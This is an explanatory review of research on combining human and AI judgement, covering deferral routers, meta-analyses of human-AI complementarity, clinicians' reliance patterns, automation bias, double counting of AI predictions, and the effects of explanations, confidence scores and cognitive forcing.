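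In British breast cancer screening, two readers examine each mammogram and further review settles disagreements. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases, for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. CoDoC was compared with the AI alone as well as with clinicians, so these results count as complementarity.

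All of these figures are retrospective. The researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between the AI's answers and decisions that clinicians had already made during ordinary work. The calculation assumes that the clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had been reading cases that an AI had set aside as doubtful.

### How people respond to deferred cases

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on the task of detecting whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. On past labels, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the classifier 97.2%, and the oracle ceiling was 99.4%. The researchers built a router that deferred the 1% of images with the most doubtful scores. They then showed each of 198 new participants 80 of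 these images, chosen so that the classifier was correct on half of them.

Participants who received no message about an image were right 58.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred the image, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing the classifier's prediction reduced accuracy overall. Without a deferral notice, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the classifier's correct answers without seeing them, so its wrong predictions could change more of their answers.

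When only 1% of images are deferred, a difference of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on those images changes the system's total accuracy by 0.035 points. The larger benefit was in labour. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need about 3 hours a month to check the deferred images, compared with about 300 to check all of them. But in a hospital that defers a third of its scans, the wording of the message could matter as much as the choice of router. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same messages to work everywhere.

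In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system routes each case by choosing both an expert and a source of advice for that expert. Suppose that a nurse errs in 20% of cases unaided and 8% with a laboratory result, while a specialist errs in 12% either way. If the result costs as much as two percentage points of error and the two people's time costs the same, the best choice is the nurse with the result, for a total of 10 points against the specialist's 12. A router that compared only unaided accuracy would choose the specialist. But training requires every expert's unaided answer to every case, and further answers with the advice. Collecting these is laborious when the experts are people, though easy when they are software.

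### When the person's accuracy changes

Most routers are also designed as if a person stays equally accurate throughout a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore give the rejector the time and whether the person's recent answers were right, so that it defers to the person less as they tire.

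On chest X-rays, this raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.837. But the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the pattern of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The result shows that the method can follow a large change in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much a real hospital would gain.

They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same answers. The fatigue itself is also uncertain. The researchers found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, but the dataset has 2,571 annotators who labelled 200 images each, so several drops of this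 size could occur by chance.

Another problem for a router that adapts is that it observes the person's accuracy only on the cases it defers to them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check the person's current accuracy.

### Measuring the effect of deferral in use

People may behave differently once a router is running, so its effect has to be measured in use. Comparing total accuracy before and after the router is introduced is not enough, because the cases may have become easier. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened in the same case without it.

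The effect of deferral on accuracy is simple to measure when the algorithm's answers are also available for deferred cases. Suppose a website's moderation system defers 1,000 posts to people, who judge 780 correctly, and the algorithm would have judged 700 correctly. Deferral improved accuracy on those posts by eight percentage points. If they make up a tenth of all posts, it improved the system's overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

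Sometimes either a person or an algorithm judges each case, but not both, as when a hospital's doctors diagnose some patients and an algorithm diagnoses the rest. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Most routers give each case a score and defer it to a person if the score is above a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be almost equally difficult to diagnose, so a jump in accuracy there is probably due to who made the diagnosis. If the algorithm is right about 72% of patients just below the threshold and doctors are right about 78% just above it, deferral raises accuracy by about six percentage points for patients near the threshold.

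A positive jump suggests that the hospital should lower the threshold and send doctors slightly more patients, and a negative one suggests the opposite. The comparison uses the answers doctors give while working with the router, so it includes any effect of fatigue or of knowing that a case was deferred. But it measures the effect of deferring to doctors only near the threshold. The jump would be the same whether doctors were much better than the algorithm with the most difficult patients or no better at all.

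## Checking whether people override the algorithm in the right cases

Fixed rules, hybrid models and routers combine predictions by formula. A person who is shown the algorithm's prediction combines it with their own judgement informally, so researchers have to judge the combination by its results, comparing the accuracy of the final answers with that of the person alone and the algorithm alone. If the person gave an answer before seeing the algorithm's, researchers can also count how often the person was right to override it.

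### What experiments find on average

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 effect sizes.

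The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or time. To compare them, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a combination that is 2.3 points less accurate than the better single source has a g of −0.23. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same 2.3 points would give −0.46 if the standard deviation were 5, so you can't tell from g alone how many extra errors people made.

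| Combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better single source | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

On average, then, the combinations showed augmentation but did worse than the better single source. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), says the teams did not surpass AI working alone. The last row is more favourable than that suggests, although its interval includes zero. The average combination did worse against the better single source because that source was the AI for 249 of the effect sizes and people for the other 121.

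The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, combinations performed worse than the better single source (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, g was 0.19. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, and the true average effect for those tasks could be zero.

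### When the person is the better source

How well the combination did depended most on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. It did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54), but outperformed people alone when they were more accurate (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. Participants saw the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate it was on that type of item.

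| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who copied the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases would also have reached 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews. On the birds, random copying could only have given between 73% and 81%, but the participants reached 90%. They must have used the AI's answers selectively there, or looked again and found answers they had missed.

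Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. A simpler mechanism could explain part of the pattern. Suppose people follow the AI in a random 20% of cases and otherwise keep their own answer. If they are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined accuracy is 72%, eight points below the better source. Swapping the two accuracies gives 78%, only two points below. People who mostly keep their own answers therefore lose more when the AI is better, however well they judge when to trust themselves. But random copying cannot explain the gains when people are better, because it never beats the better source.

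### How far to trust the average

The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive. Some of those will be due to chance, but complementarity was not rare.

The losses came mostly from earlier studies and simpler systems. The effect size (g), relative to the better of the human or the algorithm alone, was −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. It was −0.59 for simple statistical models and −0.02 for deep learning. Because publication year and system type overlap, it is unclear from these data whether better AI, better study designs or different tasks explain the difference.

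The experiments also mix doctors, students and paid online workers. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments that compared the same people with and without AI (0.74) than in those that compared separate groups (0.52). Smaller studies tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that journals favour such results and that 0.64 is too high. The researchers found no sign of this in the comparison with the better single source.

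In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer raised a more basic objection to an early, 25-paper version of Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The reviewer argued that institutions keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare but very harmful errors, which average performance does not capture. The reviewer added that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. Suppose that a person who checks an AI's output adds ten ordinary errors per 1,000 cases but prevents one that does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones. The person makes the system less accurate but much less harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. The reviewer assumed that people catch the very harmful errors, but Vaccaro and colleagues' data cannot show whether they do.

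Another reviewer doubted that a strong AI improving a weak person's results should be called synergy, since a search engine or PowerPoint can do the same. The researchers then called that result "augmentation". A third reviewer said that pooling the cases where people were better with those where the AI was better hid important information. The researchers added separate analyses, which gave −0.53 where the AI was better and 0.39 where people were, close to the figures above.

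### Newer evidence on generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covered few systems that generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only such systems, and its set of studies is almost entirely new. AI agents search for papers, decide which to include, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new studies appear. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

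The result is much the same as before. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because the other 397 of the 451 experiments did not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the estimate is −0.20. So the improvement between 2020 and 2023 did not carry over to generative AI, at least in the studies that allow a comparison.

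Automation can introduce errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Two AI systems may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent human audit.

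Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three such experiments, and their results were mixed. In one, physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient's movements, and the AI then produced the assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 93%. In another, AI-written summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The 2026 data contain more such experiments, but the link between dividing the work and better results is a correlation, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

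In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a clearer success. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above the model's own. Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 39% of the time alone, still raised it by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. A conversation lets people ask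 for a missing step or challenge a mistake. But it also gives the model several attempts at a question, so part of the gain might be possible without the person. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger one would leave people less to add on questions like these.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to it. On average, people who saw the AI's answer did better than either people alone or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to an oracle. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. When the researchers treated the questions as a random sample, the advantage over the better of people alone and the AI alone held for only two of the three tasks. On the third, a test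 of logical reasoning, it might not recur with new questions.

### The eight reliance patterns

To show which overrides helped, Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight reliance patterns, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right. Here are the counts for the knee MRI study described at the start and for a study in which endoscopists judged whether growths in the bowel were adenomas, which can become cancerous.

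| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted correct advice | 46 | 827 |
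| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a shared wrong answer | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared wrong answer | 82 | 1,126 |
| | | | **Total** | **1,548** | **10,580** |

The final answer does better than the AI's whenever the person rightly rejects advice or abandons a shared wrong answer, and worse whenever the person does the opposite. In numbers of decisions,

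gain over the AI = (wrong advice rejected − correct advice rejected) + (shared wrong answers abandoned − shared right answers abandoned).

For the knee scans this is (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46, or three percentage points of the 1,548 decisions. The gain over the person has the same second bracket:

gain over the person = (correct advice accepted − wrong advice accepted) + (shared wrong answers abandoned − shared right answers abandoned).

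The net gain here is (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15, or one percentage point. This raised the radiologists' accuracy from 76% to 77%, while the AI scored 80%.

Complementarity requires both gains to be positive. Campagner and colleagues prove a simpler version for the case where the final answer never departs from one the person and the AI agree on, which makes the second bracket zero. In that case, the person must be right more than half the time when overriding the AI, and the AI must be right more than half the time when the person switches to its answer. The first condition is Meehl's count of real and imagined broken legs. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition needs checking, because final answers that beat the AI also beat the person. If the person is more accurate, only the second needs checking.

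The radiologists met the second condition but not the first. The AI was right in 46 of the 67 cases (69%) where they switched to its answer, but they were right in only 202 of the 440 cases (46%) where they overrode it. The endoscopists met both conditions. They were right in 79% of their overrides, and the AI was right in 60% of their switches. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, even though the AI's own accuracy was only 73%.

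In the ulcerative colitis study, one of the three that showed complementarity, the clinicians ended with 70 more right answers than they started with. They gained 33 of these by accepting correct advice more often than wrong advice. The other 37, more than half of the gain, came from changing answers that matched the AI's. Those answers had been wrong 52 times and right 15 times. Perhaps the clinicians simply did better on a second look.

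### Did clinicians trust the AI too much?

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can make people over-reliant and so discourage them from correcting its errors. The AI was the better source in all four cases, but the counts suggest that people relied on it too little.

| Study | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Accepted wrong advice after a right first answer | Gain over the better single source |
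|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) | −3.0 points |
| ECG | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) | −3.6 |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) | −5.6 |
| Capsule endoscopy | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) | −0.5 |
| Spinal X-rays | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | +9.4 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) | +1.6 |
| Colorectal lesions | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | +3.4 |

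In the four failures, clinicians lost 1,339 right answers by rejecting correct advice, about eight times the 169 they lost by accepting wrong advice. Even if they had never accepted wrong advice, they would have been less accurate than the AI in three of the four studies. The exception is capsule endoscopy, where they fell short of the AI by only 21 answers in 4,480. The radiologists would have matched the AI's accuracy if they had accepted correct advice 46 more times.

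The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions achieved complementarity, even though they accepted wrong advice more readily than any group of clinicians that failed to achieve it. They succeeded because they accepted correct advice more than three-quarters of the time. They overrode the AI in 47% of disagreements, whereas the radiologists overrode it in 87% and were usually wrong to do so.

The AI's higher accuracy makes complementarity harder to achieve. Only the AI was right in 284 of the knee decisions, and only the radiologist was right in 223, so radiologists who kept their first answer equally often in both groups would have rejected correct advice more often than wrong advice. They were somewhat selective, keeping 84% of their wrong answers and 91% of their right ones, but not selective enough to make up for the difference in accuracy.

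These figures do not rule out over-reliance in other settings. In all seven studies, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them reluctant to change their own. People may accept the AI's answer more easily if they see it first, and they may stop checking a tool they have used for years.

### What the counts leave uncertain

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, including all four failures. The other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used a real one, and both showed complementarity. When researchers simulate an AI, they choose where it makes errors, and those errors may be harder or easier to spot than a real system's. But the AI was also more accurate than the people in all the failures and less accurate in all the successes, so we can't tell from seven studies whether this or the simulation explains the results. In the 2024 meta-analysis,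 experiments with a simulated AI did not differ clearly from those with deep learning.

Some totals are also larger than the study descriptions imply. Seven orthopaedists judging 12 X-rays would make 84 decisions, but the table contains 288, perhaps because they judged the same images under several conditions. Repeated judgements of a few images by a few people carry less information than the same number of separate cases, which is another reason to be cautious about the nine-point gain.

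The colorectal counts come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). The 21 endoscopists watched 504 videos, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. A laboratory examination of each lesion supplied the true diagnosis. After allowing for differences between doctors and lesions, correct advice multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. If a doctor had a 50% chance of diagnosing a lesion correctly without advice, correct advice would raise that chance to 78% and wrong advice would lower it to 35%.

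The AI could also leave a lesion undecided. One of Reverberi and colleagues' two measures of its accuracy counts such outputs as errors. The 73% figure seems to do the same, because the total of 10,580 decisions includes almost every possible pairing of doctor and video. If so, some of the 954 cases of "rejected wrong advice" were ones in which the AI gave no clear advice, and the doctors were worse at spotting its errors than they appear.

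The gap between sessions also makes individual changes of answer hard to interpret. A doctor may judge the same video differently two weeks later without any help, which probably explains many of the 418 times that endoscopists abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. The radiologists did so only 12 times. Ordinary inconsistency may also explain some of the cases in which endoscopists seemed to accept or reject the AI's advice. Practice could have contributed to the improvement too, since every doctor worked without the AI first, although nobody told them which answers were right. A control group that judged the videos twice without the AI would have shown how many of the changes, and how much of the three-point gain, came from the AI.

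## How people use a prediction they are shown

Reliance patterns show how often people keep or change an answer, but not why. Experiments have identified some habits that lead people to ignore correct predictions and others that lead them to accept wrong ones.

### Too little weight and too much

People often give advice too little weight. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. One group of 220 people made an estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. On average they moved only 32% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, so someone who had put the risk at 20% and then saw 60% would end at about 33%. Noti and Chen scored each estimate as one minus its squared error. The group scored 0.770, compared with 0.719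 for people without the algorithm, but would have scored 0.802 by copying the algorithm.

Anchoring means starting from a number one has just seen and adjusting it too little. In Green and Chen's earlier experiment on the same task, people predicted most accurately when they had to give their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Those who saw the algorithm's estimate first may have anchored on it and thought less about the defendant. But people who answer first can anchor on their own answer instead, which may be why Noti and Chen's participants changed their estimates so little.

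Automation bias means accepting an algorithm's output when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation found it 8% of the time, and chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time.

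In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without AI.

People can become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to forecast how well business students had done, using facts from their applications. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just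 seen it outperform them. Four further studies had similar results. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others often cite this work as showing how much people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing one err.

### Whether more trust would help

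Persuading people to trust an algorithm more would reduce underweighting and aversion but increase automation bias. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that the net effect depends on who is more accurate. If a person is right 70% of the time, an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases both are right in about 560, only the person is right in about 140, and only the algorithm is right in about 240. If the person switches to the algorithm's answer in 30% of the cases where only the person was right and 60% of those where only the algorithm was right, the person ends with 560 + 98 + 144 = 802 right answers.

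If greater trust raises both switching rates by 20 percentage points, the total rises to 822. But if the person is right 80% of the time and the algorithm 70%, the same increase in trust reduces the total from 812 to 792. In general, the change in accuracy equals the increase in switching multiplied by the algorithm's accuracy minus the person's. A wider gap between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice helps in both situations.

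Trust can grow without any such improvement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the findings and others almost none. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it, and we can't tell which from rates of agreement.

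### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating a prediction as new evidence when it is based on something they have already seen. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 160 of them and 200 of the 800 patients without pneumonia. A radiologist who sees a shadow should put the chance of pneumonia at 160 ÷ 360, or 44%, and so answer "no pneumonia". An AI that detects the same shadow also gives 44%. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the radiologist no new information, so the chance is still 44%.

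Now suppose the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The odds of pneumonia before the X-ray were 200:800, or 0.25. The AI's 44% corresponds to odds of 160:200, or 0.8, so to the radiologist it looks like evidence that multiplies the odds by 3.2. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 0.8 by 3.2 gives 2.56, or a 72% chance. The radiologist now answers "pneumonia" for all 360 patients with a shadow and is wrong about 200 of them instead of 160, even though the AI's prediction was correct and both estimates put the chance of pneumonia below 50%.

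### The experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this mistake among professional radiologists. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The radiologist then gave a probability for each condition and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without clinical histories. The researchers counted a condition as truly present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

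The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The first design avoids memory effects, while the other two show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes between conditions.

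The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

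On average, the gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted a very low chance of disease, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

Underweighting cannot explain the harm. If a radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, any change of decision is one that the full evidence would also support. To test whether double counting was responsible, Agarwal and colleagues used the equation

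log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI factor).

The own odds are the odds the radiologist gave without the AI. The AI factor is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if not. If the radiologist reasons correctly, b and d are both 1, and the AI factor is calculated among patients who look alike to the radiologist. In the pneumonia example, the correct factor is 1 because every patient with a shadow gets the same AI prediction. A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses 3.2 instead.

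The researchers fitted the equation with the AI factor calculated both ways. The version that ignores the overlap fitted much better, with a weight of 0.88 on the radiologists' own odds and only 0.26 on the AI factor. So the radiologists both gave the AI too little weight and double counted the overlap. The low weight doesn't cancel the double counting. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who gave full weight to the X-ray and 0.26 to the AI factor would still reach 52% and answer "pneumonia". Telling that radiologist to trust the AI more would move the estimate further from 44%.

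Another check groups the cases by how double counting should shift the radiologist's estimate. Error here is the gap between the estimated probability and the specialists' answer (1 or 0).

| Shift implied by double counting | Share of cases | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
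| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The radiologists improved only in the first group. The effects in the three groups almost cancel out when weighted by each group's share, which matches the lack of an average gain.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists raise their estimates but avoid lowering them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. This does not fit the data, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI's probabilities. The researchers had not preregistered the equation they fitted. CheXpert also dates from 2019, so the size of each mistake may differ with newer systems.

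Individual results varied widely, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. But in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Explanations

Explanations might help people notice when an algorithm's reasoning makes no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants, in the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and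 others saw an explanation as well, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

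Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and admission questions when it was wrong, because people found the explanations persuasive either way. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its correct answers roughly cancels a loss of five points on its wrong ones. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

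Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers the AI was unsure about, but were no more accurate overall. Explanations written by a person did no better, although participants tended to find them more useful.

The study did not test the effect on speed. Of the participants who mentioned using the highlights in reviews, about 30% said they used them to read faster. However, a reader who skims may miss the sentence that shows the AI is wrong.

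### Confidence scores

In the beer experiment, the AI was correct on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose people followed it on the first group and used their own judgement on the second, where they were right 82% of the time. They would accept the AI's one mistake in the first group, but would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, or 89%, which is what participants achieved. Participants may not have followed this exact rule, but the calculation shows how a confidence score can produce complementarity without any explanation of the AI's predictions.

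A confidence score is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by giving each of 110 people advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were right about 55% of the time before the advice. Afterwards, the groups using these four AIs were right 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% of the time, and accuracy was higher where the AI's confidence was more informative. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%. This is possible because that group was right 57% of the time before the advice. If their errors were independent of the AI's, choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it would give an accuracy of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 81%.

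Tiwari and colleagues' forecasting test showed that language models do not always provide such a useful signal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. Seeing the assistant's verdict and confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy, but seeing search results and selected evidence did.

Showing people a confidence score can add little time to their work. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities, which are a form of confidence score, each reading took about 4% longer, or about seven seconds on an average reading of 2.8 minutes.

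### Asking people to think first

In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before accepting the AI's suggestion about a meal. Participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The researchers compared these with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. The table shows the share of meals for which people found the right ingredient.

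| | Alone | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people without the AI. They also seem to have missed some of its correct suggestions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Everyone would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 75% of the time. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking.

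Making people think first is more useful when wrong advice is common or especially harmful. If the AI had been wrong about half of the meals and people had behaved the same way, those who had to think first would have been right 47% of the time, compared with 40% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

The clearest drawback is the wait, which adds 30 seconds to every decision. Bansal and colleagues point out that when people answer first, the AI also can't save any of the time they need to reach an unaided answer. People disliked the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions only for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

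### Showing predictions only in some cases

Another option is to show a prediction only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen trained a model to select these cases using the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own first estimate. They compared this model with other ways of choosing when to show the estimate, in an experiment in which 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants.

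| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Average move towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 32% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 77% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 81% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 79% |

The model showed the estimate in 37% of cases and made the right choice in 74%. Its advantage over always showing the estimate was small but statistically significant. The last row shows the score when an oracle chose the cases.

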